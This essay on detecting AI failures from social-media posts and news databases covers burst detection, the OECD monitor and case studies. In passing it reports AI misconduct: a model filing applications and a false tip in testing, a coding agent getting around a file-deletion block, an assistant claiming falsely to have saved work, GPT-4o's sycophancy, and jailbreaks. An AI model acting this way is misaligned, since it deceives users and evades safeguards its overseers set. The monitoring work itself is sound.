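Garcia-Herranz, Moro Egido and colleagues (2012), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, applied the idea to six months of Twitter data from 2009, covering 40 million users. They drew five random groups of 50,000 users and, for each, an equally large group of accounts that its members followed. They compared when the two kinds of groups first used each of 32 widespread hashtags. The followed accounts' average first use was earlier for 30 of the hashtags, and their mean lead across all 32 was 7.1 days.

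A second test used 24 hashtags that first appeared during the study and were eventually used more than 20,000 times. The friends led in about 80% of repeated trials, by a few hours to 20 days. To see whether the leads could have arisen without person-to-person spread, the team shuffled the times when people used each hashtag. For about 65% of the hashtags, the real lead fell outside the range that shuffling produced.

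The 7.1 days are the gap between the two groups' average times of first use, not a lead over the news or an event. The #openwebawards example comes closer to an alert, because a day-by-day comparison of the groups would have shown a statistically significant difference on day 13, 15 days before the estimated peak.

Garcia-Herranz and colleagues distinguish contagion, in which a message passes from person to person, from broadcast, in which everyone is equally likely to receive it. Central people receive the message earlier only under contagion. Most AI failures probably resemble a broadcast. If a software update makes a chatbot give harmful advice, it affects all users at once, regardless of their social connections, so the best sensors for the fault itself would be the people who use the product most. Contagion begins afterwards, if a user's screenshot goes viral, and central people could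 then give early warning of the publicity. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are an exception. Users pass them on to one another, so central accounts may well see them early.

Low post counts are another obstacle. Most hashtags in the study had fewer than a few hundred users. If 300 of 40 million users post about a topic, a random group of 50,000 would include, on average, only about 0.4 of them. Many AI failures would get far fewer than 300 posts.

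Which accounts to monitor also depends on what the recipient wants to know. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compares three ways of choosing sensors and finds that monitoring the most connected people gives the earliest warning of diseases that spread weakly, but can give a misleading picture of the general situation. Following a few hundred prominent accounts could be reasonable for a press office that wants to know which AI failure is about to go viral, but not for a regulator that wants to know how often chatbots give dangerous advice.

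### Where people report AI failures

The places where users might report AI failures attract different people, who notice different things. The table gives expectations based on how each source works, not measured rates.

| Source | Who posts | What they tend to notice | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Enthusiasts, developers, journalists, some people harmed | Striking answers, often with a screenshot | Dull or embarrassing failures |
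| Reddit | Regular users of one product | Changes after an update, with details in the replies | Occasional users |
| Code repositories | Programmers using public software | Deleted files and ignored instructions, often with logs and version numbers | Harm to consumers, and faults in private code |
| Developer forums | Customers building on a company's models | Outages, and changes in a model's behaviour | What happens to the customers' own users |
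| App reviews | Consumers | Crashes, billing and upsetting replies | Exact times and evidence |
| Complaint lines | People harmed, and their relatives | Lost money, injury and fraud | Cases where nobody realises that AI was involved |
| News | Journalists | Deaths, lawsuits and famous companies | Minor and routine failures |

Code repositories probably offer the best precision per post. A programmer who reports that an agent deleted a folder wants a fix, so they have a reason to be exact, and a log is easier to check than a screenshot of a chat. But a pipeline that read only repositories would miss almost all cases of teenagers harmed by companion chatbots. App reviews come from many ordinary users but give little detail. By the greedy algorithm's logic, a second source should be unlike the first, even if it looks worse on its own.

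Complaint lines receive some of the most serious cases, but only the organisation that runs the line can read most of them. A regulator could combine public posts with the complaints it receives, and a developer could combine them with its support tickets, but an outside researcher usually has only the posts.

Confidentiality also keeps some failures out of every public source. A hospital or law firm whose AI system mishandles a client's file can't post the transcript, and may have good reasons not to mention the failure. People who have told a chatbot about an illness or an affair may also prefer to keep quiet. Companies have legal reasons for silence too. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Public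 sources therefore probably under-represent failures of AI used at work, perhaps most where the data are most sensitive.

### Failures that nobody posts about

Like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model filed during an internal test probably led to no public post at the time. No real applicant was waiting to hear about them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed one in May 2026 and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them when the episode came to light.

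An alert in May could have given Anthropic about three months to correct the test before the model filed the other 19. No public source could have provided that alert, because the only records were Anthropic's transcripts and the State Department's files, where one incomplete form presumably looked like any other.

In such cases, the developer or whoever receives the model's output has to detect the incident. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance that introduced the control incident also creates channels for developers to share incidents and near misses with three agencies, but using them is voluntary. As models do more of their work inside companies without a user present, the share of failures that social media can reveal may fall even if the total rises.

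### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor shows what happens when a pipeline reads only the news. It relies on Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The OECD describes the rest of the process:

1. The monitor retrieves events that carry tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".
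2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and labels each as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models repeat the labelling on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm.
5. The monitor finds the ten most similar entries it already has, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

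The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, so that the press has time to cover a story and Event Registry has time to group the articles. An entry therefore appears at least a day after the news. Articles published after those four days are likely to become a separate event, so a long-running case may appear several times.

The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day and an average of 30. Using one or the other as the base rate changes a filter's estimated precision. The filter in the earlier example had a precision of 15% with 10 real cases among 1,000 daily events, but would reach 36% with 30.

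Some of the monitor's entries are hard to reconcile with the OECD's own definitions. In March 2026, it recorded a study as an incident. The entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026), summarises research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which had documented nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving users. Many of these may well have been incidents, but a single entry covers them all and is dated to the press coverage. The cases came from six months of users' posts, so somebody relying on the monitor would have learned of the earliest ones months late, and only because researchers had read the posts and journalists had reported on the research.

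The articles behind this entry also show how uncertain the labels are. The model classified most of them as describing harm that had occurred, but it labelled one a "hazard", with the explanation that "no direct harm has been reported". The entry took the majority label. The sources include a post on the political forum Democratic Underground, although the OECD describes them as "reputable international news outlets".

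Another odd entry concerns swimming pools in the German state of Hesse, several of which were using cameras and AI in June 2026 to warn lifeguards when a swimmer might be drowning. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists this as a hazard, although no article reported a fault. The model's explanation is that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm", or to harm if it failed. A hazard should plausibly lead to an incident, but by the model's reasoning almost any safety device would qualify. Of the 16 most recent entries at the end of that June, eight were hazards, and three of those concerned systems meant to prevent accidents or disasters: the pool cameras, an app by Mexican students that predicts forest fires, and a disaster map for a South Korean city.

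Newer models might avoid the swimming pool mistake, because the definition already rules it out, but they could not correct for the press's choice of stories. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the monitor for US incidents that affected workers and got 600 results, concentrated in arts and entertainment. Hollywood's strikes had received heavy coverage, and Ledford warns that the monitor may over-represent heavily covered sectors, regardless of how exposed their workers are to AI. The entries searched predate the current labelling method, but the monitor still relies on news.

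### Testing a news-based record against a mandatory one

California has a record of self-driving car collisions that is independent of the news. It requires companies that test the cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the media. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74.

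The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Late reporting explains little of the weak correlation, because shifting the series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant result, and the highest correlation was 0.199, at two months.

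The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from each record. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The records agreed in 13 of the 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Agreement was impossible in the 46 months when the database contained no incidents, because California had at least one collision every month.

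The database also missed changes in the trend. An algorithm that looks for abrupt shifts found five in the collision reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. The shifts it found only in the collision reports probably include changes to testing during the pandemic and the suspension of the operator Cruise.

The mismatch arises partly because the two sources cover different incidents. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas supervised by a human driver, which the state's reports exclude. California also counts minor collisions, such as a scraped bumper, that journalists have little reason to cover. A comparison limited to serious collisions in the state might have shown a closer match. Even so, self-driving cars are among the most heavily reported AI systems, and their failures happen on public streets. If the number of news stories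 follows the number of collisions so poorly for self-driving cars, a rise in stories about chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots are causing more harm.

The database can still help with early warning, because one news report can reveal a serious new kind of failure even if the monthly totals are meaningless. But a developer or regulator should investigate alerts from the news as individual cases and be wary of inferring a trend from how many there are.

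### Correcting for delay and exposure

Incident counts tend to look lower for recent months because some reports haven't arrived yet. The mean reporting delay for the self-driving cases was 170 days, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day.

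Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting, which means estimating the present total from an incomplete count. In its simplest form,

estimated incidents = incidents recorded so far ÷ share normally recorded by this point

If 40% of incidents normally reach a database within a month, and the database has 12 from last month, the estimated total for that month is 30. This method depends on reporting delays staying about the same, and it can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

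The second correction is for exposure, meaning how much people use a system. If incidents double from 10 to 20 while use triples from one million to three million conversations, the rate falls from 10 to about 6.7 incidents per million conversations. The counts alone would make the system look more dangerous than before.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of self-driving incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more miles, so the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so we can't conclude from these figures that the cars became safer.

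Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so the team instead counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, given to eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. After adjusting for these weighted counts and for media attention, they dated the rise in deepfake risk to March 2022, though the raw counts surged only in 2023. The result also held for half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but stars measure interest in a tool, not how often people use it to commit fraud.

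The OECD divides the number of incidents by the total number of AI-related news events. In January 2026, OECD (2026) reported that incidents were increasing in number but stable as a share of these events, while the monitor's own page says the share has gone down. Neither trend is much evidence about safety, because if AI companies launched twice as many products and journalists wrote twice as many stories about them, the share would halve with the same amount of harm. For chatbots, the useful denominator would be the number of conversations or tasks, which usually only the developer has.

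Neither the raw counts nor their statistical corrections recovered the phases in California's data, so Abraham and colleagues want panels of specialists to judge the phases, as public health agencies did with imperfect data during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that people will make such judgements anyway. For example, the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

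To show what a panel could do, the team read the database's self-driving reports without California's data. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so incidents depend mainly on miles driven, and looked for new deployments. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They say two of these match the most policy-relevant shifts in the data.

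Reading the reports did provide context that the counts alone lacked. But the researchers did the reading themselves, already knowing the industry's history, and they acknowledge that they found changes in deployment, not in risk. Their main assumption would also be unsafe for chatbots, because an update can make a model worse overnight for everyone who uses it. A better test would have specialists who had not seen the official figures classify each month from the database's reports, and then calculate kappa again.

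## Detecting a surge of posts about one failure

Once a pipeline has its sources, it needs a rule for when to raise an alert. The simplest rule is to raise one when the number of posts jumps well above normal. This has worked very well for earthquakes and website outages. It should also work for AI failures that many people notice at about the same time, but many AI failures are not noticed that way.

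### Comparing a count with its usual level

The USGS earthquake detector borrows its rule from seismology, where it picks out an arriving wave from background vibration. Earle and colleagues raise an alert when

*S* > *m* × *L* + *b*

*S* is the number of posts in the last minute, and *L* is the average number per minute over the hour before it. *b* sets the detection threshold when nobody has been posting about earthquakes, and *m* sets how much that threshold rises as *L* increases. The last three columns show the posts per minute that *S* has to exceed at each of the detector's three settings.

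| Setting | *m* | *b* | No background | 1 post a minute | 10 posts a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Conservative | 19 | 9 | 9 | 28 | 199 |

In an hour with no background posts, the conservative setting is slightly easier to trigger than the moderate one, but with ten background posts a minute it is about four times harder. Raising either number removes false alerts, but the detector then misses smaller earthquakes and reacts later to any that build up slowly.

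Lengthening the short window smooths out chance flurries of posts, but the window takes longer to fill. Lengthening the background window makes a slow rise less likely to become part of the baseline before anyone notices it, but the ordinary difference between night and day can start to look like an event.

Motoyama, Meeder and colleagues, in *Measuring Online Service Availability Using Twitter*, used a threshold that also adapts to how erratic the counts are. They counted posts saying that a service "is down" in five-minute intervals, and kept a running average in which an observation from 15 minutes ago has half the weight of the current one. The threshold was

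running average + *ε* × typical deviation from it

with *ε* set to 2. If a service usually gets 4 such posts per interval and the typical deviation is 1.5, the threshold is 7. The detector raised an alarm only after two intervals in a row had reached the threshold. Acting on one produced many false alarms, and waiting for three missed too many outages. Each extra interval also adds five minutes of delay.

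### Kleinberg's two-state model

Posts arrive unevenly, with flurries and pauses even during a real event. A simple threshold can therefore report several short bursts where there was one long one. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, dealt with this by making it costly to change one's mind. The method, which Kleinberg first wanted for organising e-mail, treats a stream as switching between a usual state with a low rate of posts and a burst state with a high one. It then looks for the sequence of states that explains the gaps between posts at the lowest total cost:

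cost = *k* × ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) + the sum, over all gaps, of (*αx* − ln *α*)

Here *k* is the number of changes of state, and *p* is the probability of a change before any given post. For each gap, *x* is its length and *α* is the rate of posts in the state assigned to it. The first part of the formula penalises changes of state, and the second penalises a state whose rate fits the gaps badly.

Suppose a chatbot usually gets one complaint an hour, the burst state means four an hour, and *p* is 5%. The penalty for one change of state is then ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. If complaints start arriving six minutes (0.1 hours) apart, the penalty for each gap is 0.10 in the usual state and 0.4 − ln 4, or −0.99, in the burst state.

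| Complaints so far | Gaps | Cost of staying in the usual state | Cost of switching to the burst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

A burst becomes the better explanation at the fourth complaint, 18 minutes after the first. Two complaints that happen to come close together don't trigger a detection.

Lowering *p* lets fewer chance clusters of complaints trigger an alert, but it also delays alerts, especially for mild bursts. At 1%, the penalty for a change of state is 4.60, and the alert comes after six complaints and 30 minutes. If the complaints come 15 minutes apart instead, the delay is 75 minutes at 5% and two hours at 1%.

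The other setting is the ratio between the two rates. With a ratio of four, any gap longer than about 28 minutes counts as evidence against a burst, so a steady complaint every half hour would never raise an alert, even though that is double the usual rate. A ratio of two would eventually catch it. The suitable ratio is higher for short, intense bursts than for long, mild ones. Kleinberg's full model has many states, so it can represent a short, intense burst within a long, mild one.

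For documents that arrive in batches, Kleinberg uses the share that are relevant instead of the gaps between arrivals. This is useful for AI products because the number of posts about them varies widely. If complaints normally make up 2% of the posts about a chatbot, a launch that raises both total posts and complaints tenfold leaves the share at 2%, and the model detects no burst.

The method can also add up weak evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 posts a day and complaints make up 4% of them in the burst state. A day with 40 complaints raises the burst state's score by 7.9 relative to the usual state, which exceeds the switching penalty of 2.94, so the method switches immediately. A day with 30 complaints raises it by only 0.8, so switching takes four such days in a row.

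Kleinberg analysed complete archives and could calculate the usual rate from the whole period. A live detector has to estimate that rate from past data alone, which is difficult for a product that launched last month.

### Grouping words that rise together

A burst in one word may not tell the recipient much. Fedoryszak, Frederick and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time Event Detection on Social Data Streams*, describe how Twitter grouped rising terms into events, using its full stream of about 500 million posts a day. Every minute, the system did the following:

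1. It calculated how often each name or hashtag should have appeared recently. If a country's users wrote a million posts in a long window and 10,000 in a short one, and 2,000 of the million mentioned Claude, the expected number in the short window is 20. A much higher count makes the term a trend.
2. It measured how often pairs of trending terms appeared in the same posts. If "iphone" is in three posts and "#appleevent" is in two of those, their similarity is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.
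3. It dropped links between terms whose similarity was below a minimum, and divided the remaining network into clusters.
4. It matched each cluster with those from the minute before, so that an event kept its identity as the conversation moved on.

The minimum similarity has the most influence on which events are found. A low minimum can merge unrelated events. Raising it removes accidental links, but it also leaves more terms unlinked, and the system ignores those. In a test on one day of American posts containing 460 labelled events, the share detected fell as the minimum rose. A second setting, the resolution, controls how finely the network is divided, and setting it too high splits one event into several. Even at a low minimum similarity of 0.1, about 35% of events appeared more than once, though some of these duplicates were legitimate parts of a larger event, such as individual awards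 at a ceremony.

Reviewers judged over 95% of the clusters shown in the United States to be good, meaning that at least 90% of the terms in a cluster belonged together. This measures the coherence of clusters rather than how often an alert is right about a failure, because a coherent cluster about an awards show also counts as good.

The system extracts only names and hashtags, which is a serious limitation for detecting AI failures. From a post that says Claude has become forgetful, it would extract "Claude" but not "forgetful". Mentions of "Claude" and "Sonnet" might rise together because of a launch, a fault or a joke, and the cluster would look much the same each time. A pipeline would also have to group the words people use to describe what went wrong.

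### Results for earthquakes

According to times listed by Sakaki and colleagues, Toretter sent e-mails about ten earthquakes in August and September 2009 between 19 and 95 seconds after the shock, with a median of 31 seconds. The Japan Meteorological Agency's announcements took six minutes on average. Toretter detected 70 of 78 earthquakes when weaker ones were included, a slightly lower share than for the stronger ones alone.

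The USGS later ran its detector live. *Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets* (Earle, Guy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the detector found two or three felt earthquakes a day over more than two years, and that 9% of its detections were false, a precision of about 91%. Most detections came between 20 and 120 seconds after the earthquake began. This is stronger evidence than the 2009 test because the detector was running on new posts, and its precision held up well.

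Much of this success came from filtering. The 2009 version removed every post with a link, every retweet and every post containing the "@" sign, because these usually came from people commenting on an earthquake elsewhere. It also favoured steep rises in the number of posts. When an earthquake struck Samoa in September 2009, nobody there posted about it immediately, and the count rose gradually as news reports spread, so the detector did not trigger. The team wanted this result, because seismologists have little use for an alert about an earthquake already in the news.

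### Results for outages

Posts about outages are noisier than posts about earthquakes because people write "is down" about many things. Motoyama and colleagues tested their method on posts from 2009. It detected all eight of the known outages they had chosen in advance, raising alarms 10 to 50 minutes after the start time reported in the press. On the day of a Gmail outage in September, "is down" appeared next to the service's name 12,836 times, while a Hotmail outage in March produced only 61 such posts. A few dozen posts can therefore be enough to detect an outage if they come close together and few such posts appear at other times.

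Without a list of services to watch, the same method raised 5,358 alarms about 1,556 different things, including "attendance" and "tourism". The team then required at least one post with a hashtag such as "#gmailfail" within an hour of the alarm. This cut the total to 894 alarms about 245 things, but detection in the known cases took up to 25 minutes longer. Of the 245, 59 still seemed unrelated to technology, including several sports teams.

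Among alarms about genuine services, the team confirmed 48 of the 50 largest from news reports, but only 35 of 50 chosen at random. Some of the other 15 may have been real outages that no news outlet reported. The 15 included an apparent YouTube failure with more than 165 posts.

In *Outage Detection via Real-time Social Stream Analysis*, Augustine, Cushing and colleagues (2012) had a better record to check against, a list from Netflix of 93 outages between March and September 2011. Their system read every post that mentioned Netflix. The table compares three ways of choosing which posts to count.

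| Posts counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Those containing "is down" | 83% | 24% |
| Those without a link | 24% | 49% |
| Those a classifier labelled as complaints or outage reports | 52% | 88% |

If each correct alert concerned a separate outage, the first method found about 22 outages with 5 false alerts, and the third found 82 with about 77 false alerts. Netflix's engineers preferred to find more outages and considered a precision of about 50% acceptable. They could presumably check a false alert quickly.

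These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers tuned and tested the system on the same data. They also counted an alert as correct if it overlapped with an outage at all, so an alert near the end of an outage scored as well as one at the beginning. The system could in principle react within about two minutes of a spike, while telephone complaints took 15 to 60 minutes to reach the technical team.

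### What makes these cases easy

An earthquake shakes everyone in a region within seconds, and an outage stops everyone who tries to log in. People describe both in a few standard words. Whoever receives the alert can then check it without relying on the posts, by reading a seismometer for an earthquake or trying to load the page for an outage.

According to Twitter, the USGS also inferred that instruments were probably wrong if they indicated an earthquake in a populated area but nobody there was posting about it. A developer could not draw the same conclusion from silence about a chatbot, because the people affected might not have recognised the failure or might not have wanted to talk about it in public.

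AI incidents can be divided into shared failures, which affect many users over the same period, and isolated ones, which affect one user at a time under particular circumstances. A complete chatbot outage is a shared failure and is no harder to detect than an outage at Netflix. A faulty update is also shared, but its users may take much longer to agree that something is wrong.

### The weeks when Claude got worse

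In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company's dates for two of the bugs. One affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected some Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 requests from 26 August to 5 September.

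In a blog post of 9 September, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer complained of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in the coding tool Claude Code and said many users had known for weeks. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first reports came in early August but were hard to tell apart from the normal variation in user feedback. The company investigated only when reports became more frequent and persistent in late August. It publicly disclosed the two bugs on 8 September, 34 days after the first one began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that it had deployed fixes for all the root causes by 12 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

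The signal was probably weak at first because each user rarely encountered the fault. If a fault spoils 1% of requests, spread evenly across users, a person who makes 20 requests a day encounters it about once every five days. Claude also makes mistakes when nothing is broken, so that bad answer is unlikely to stand out. In the worst hour, on 31 August, one of the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. At that rate, the same person would get about three bad answers a day and would probably start asking whether others had the same problem.

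The earthquake detector would almost certainly have missed this. If complaints grew by 10% a day, they would rise by less than half a percent within any one hour, so the latest minute would look just like the hour before it. A detector that compared each day with the level before the rise would measure complaints at 3.8 times that level after two weeks.

Kleinberg's batched model would have worked better, because it adds up small daily increases above the normal rate. If complaints had risen from 2% to 3% of posts as soon as the first bug appeared, the version in the example above would have raised an alert after four days, more than two weeks before Anthropic began to investigate. It is unclear whether they rose that much so early. The model assumes that complaints arrive independently. If they did, with 1,000 posts a day, chance alone would push the share to 3% on about one day in 50, and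 four such days in a row would be very unlikely. In practice, one popular complaint prompts others, so runs of bad days would be more common and false alerts more frequent than the model predicts.

An alert would also have been hard to check. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long, so the company's own monitoring did not provide the kind of check that seismometers provide for reports of an earthquake. An outsider could send Claude the same test questions every day, but if a fault affects 1% of requests, it takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The tester would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake.

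Complaints are also poor evidence about causes. The users who complained were right that something was wrong, but Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If that is correct, anyone who blamed deliberate cost-cutting was mistaken. An alert should therefore report what users experienced and leave the diagnosis to the developer.

### The weekend when ChatGPT flattered everyone

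OpenAI needed much less time to react to a faulty update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

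| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Conditions for burst detection were close to ideal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had posted about the flattery that weekend, there would have been 5,000 posts. The change was also easier to recognise than an occasional bad answer because it affected the model's manner in ordinary conversations.

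Still, a detector could have saved OpenAI only a few days, because the first correction came less than four days after the release began and the company was already watching user feedback over the weekend. An alert on Friday evening might have brought the correction forward by about two days if somebody had been ready to act on it.

The longer delay came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

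A detector that counted thumbs-down ratings might well have found no surge, because the fault was that the model pleased people too much. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Public posts contained a different kind of judgement, because their writers could compare answers and consider whether so much praise was good for anybody. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) the day before the rollback that the behaviour clearly went against the company's stated approach.

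However, public posts probably gave a poor picture of the harm. OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A person who finds the flattery ridiculous has a reason to post a screenshot, but someone whose delusion ChatGPT has endorsed may be satisfied with the conversation. The burst of posts could show that the model had changed, but it may not have included the most serious cases.

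Outsiders were also at a disadvantage because they had no release date to compare the posts with. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, though it has since promised to announce even subtle changes. A public record of model updates would help an outside detector a good deal, because a rise in complaints is much more credible when it starts within hours of an update than when there has been no recent update.

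### Failures that produce no burst

Surges in isolated failures are hard to detect mostly because there are so few posts. Suppose a coding agent deletes somebody's files 30 times a month and one victim in ten posts about it. The posts then come ten days apart on average. If an update doubles the failure rate, they come five days apart, and Kleinberg's model, with a ratio of two and a switching cost of 2.94, detects the burst after 16 of these shorter gaps, or 80 days. For a fault that normally draws 100 posts a day, the same model would detect a doubling in about two hours.

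Changing the detector's settings does not help much. A detector sensitive enough to react to the second post about deleted files would also react to any two unrelated complaints posted close together. Pooling similar failures across products would raise the post counts, but the alert would no longer identify which product had got worse.

Burst detection can also miss a failure that has existed since the product's launch, because it detects changes and complaints about that failure are already part of the baseline. If a chatbot has always given dangerous advice to one user in a million, the rate of complaints may never jump. It may rise gradually as more people use the chatbot, and a moving baseline will rise with it.

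Whether a failure is shared or isolated depends on what people experience as well as its cause. If an update makes a chatbot give the wrong dose for one rare medicine, the fault reaches every user, but only the few who ask about that medicine can notice it. The failure then looks like a few unconnected mistakes. To catch it, a pipeline has to recognise a single credible post when the vast majority of posts report nothing of the kind.

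### Bursts without a failure

Product launches are the most predictable source of false bursts. *Beyond Trending Topics* notes that users often post in anticipation of planned events, such as Apple's 2010 developers' conference, so the surge may begin before the launch. Measuring complaints as a share of posts, rather than counting them, removes part of the problem. But the share may also rise, because new users make beginners' mistakes and existing users miss the previous version. A detector that ignored the days after every launch would avoid these false alerts, but it would miss faulty updates when they are most likely.

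The detector counts words, so jokes and figures of speech can produce false matches. One post that matched the phrase "is down" was about kicking Tiger Woods while he was down, and Earle and colleagues had to allow for players of the video game *Quake*. Changes in vocabulary can also create a burst. Kleinberg found that "data" and "base" surged in the titles of research papers in the late 1970s, largely because many authors wrote "database" as two words. Posts calling a chatbot "sycophantic" could likewise multiply after the word becomes fashionable, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

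Retellings are harder to deal with because they are about something real. Motoyama and colleagues saw people pass on news of an outage after the service was working again. At Netflix, news stories about the company disturbed the normal pattern of posts far more than outages did. The typical error in predicting the number of posts roughly doubled during an outage and rose to nearly eight times its normal size during a news story.

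Removing posts with links helped there, because 46% of the posts during news stories had a link, compared with 21% during outages. Equivalent filters would be more damaging for AI failures, because people often link to the conversation as proof and may tag the developer with an "@" to get its attention. The rules used to clean the earthquake data would delete both kinds of post. Twitter's trend system used a gentler filter, which removed near-identical posts and limited how much one user could contribute to a trend. This would reduce the effect of copied screenshots and crude attempts to manufacture a trend, but not of thousands of people commenting on the same screenshot in their own words.

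For earthquakes, witnesses' posts rose steeply and posts about the news rose gradually, so a detector could tell them apart. AI failures can reverse this pattern. Complaints about a real fault in Claude built up over weeks, whereas one striking screenshot can draw thousands of reactions within an hour even if only one person saw the failure. A detector that kept the USGS preference for steep rises would tend to flag the screenshot and miss the slower rise in complaints.

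## Finding single credible reports among millions of posts

If only one person posts about a failure, there is no surge to detect, so a pipeline has to judge that post on its own. Language models have made this affordable for millions of posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which the OECD's monitor recorded as a single incident, used this approach to reduce 3.4 million posts on X to 698 incidents. Nobody has measured how many of those incidents are real or how early the posts appeared.

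### How the pipeline works

The team looked for AI systems that scheme, and also for "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system either hides something or works against its user's wishes but does not clearly do both. In one case a coding agent got around a block on deleting files. In another, an assistant claimed to have saved work that it had not saved. The pipeline has four steps:

1. **Search.** A program collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The list has more than 1,000 keywords, including "without permission" and "yikes".
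2. **Screening.** A cheap language model rates each post's relevance as none, low, medium or high, with instructions to rate doubtful posts higher.
3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the post and any screenshots and gives a score from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that scheming or something like it explains better than an ordinary error does.
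4. **Deduplication.** The pipeline merges posts about the same event, so that each incident counts once.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | – |
| Passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

It makes sense for the second and third steps to use opposite instructions. The screening model should let doubtful posts through, because any report it rejects is lost for good. The scoring model then has about 1,200 posts a day to process instead of 22,000, so it can assess each one more carefully.

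Requiring an image or a link gives the model some evidence to assess, but it excludes posts that describe a failure only in words, such as one saying that an assistant deleted the user's inbox. X's users also lean towards software developers, so failures of coding agents are probably over-represented.

The 895 posts average about 1.3 per incident, but a few incidents raise that average. Nine widely shared incidents account for 161 posts, including 112 about an agent deleting somebody's e-mails. That leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents, so at least 644 of the 698 incidents, or 92%, had only one qualifying post. Kleinberg's method needed four complaints in quick succession in the earlier example, so burst detection would have missed nearly all of these incidents.

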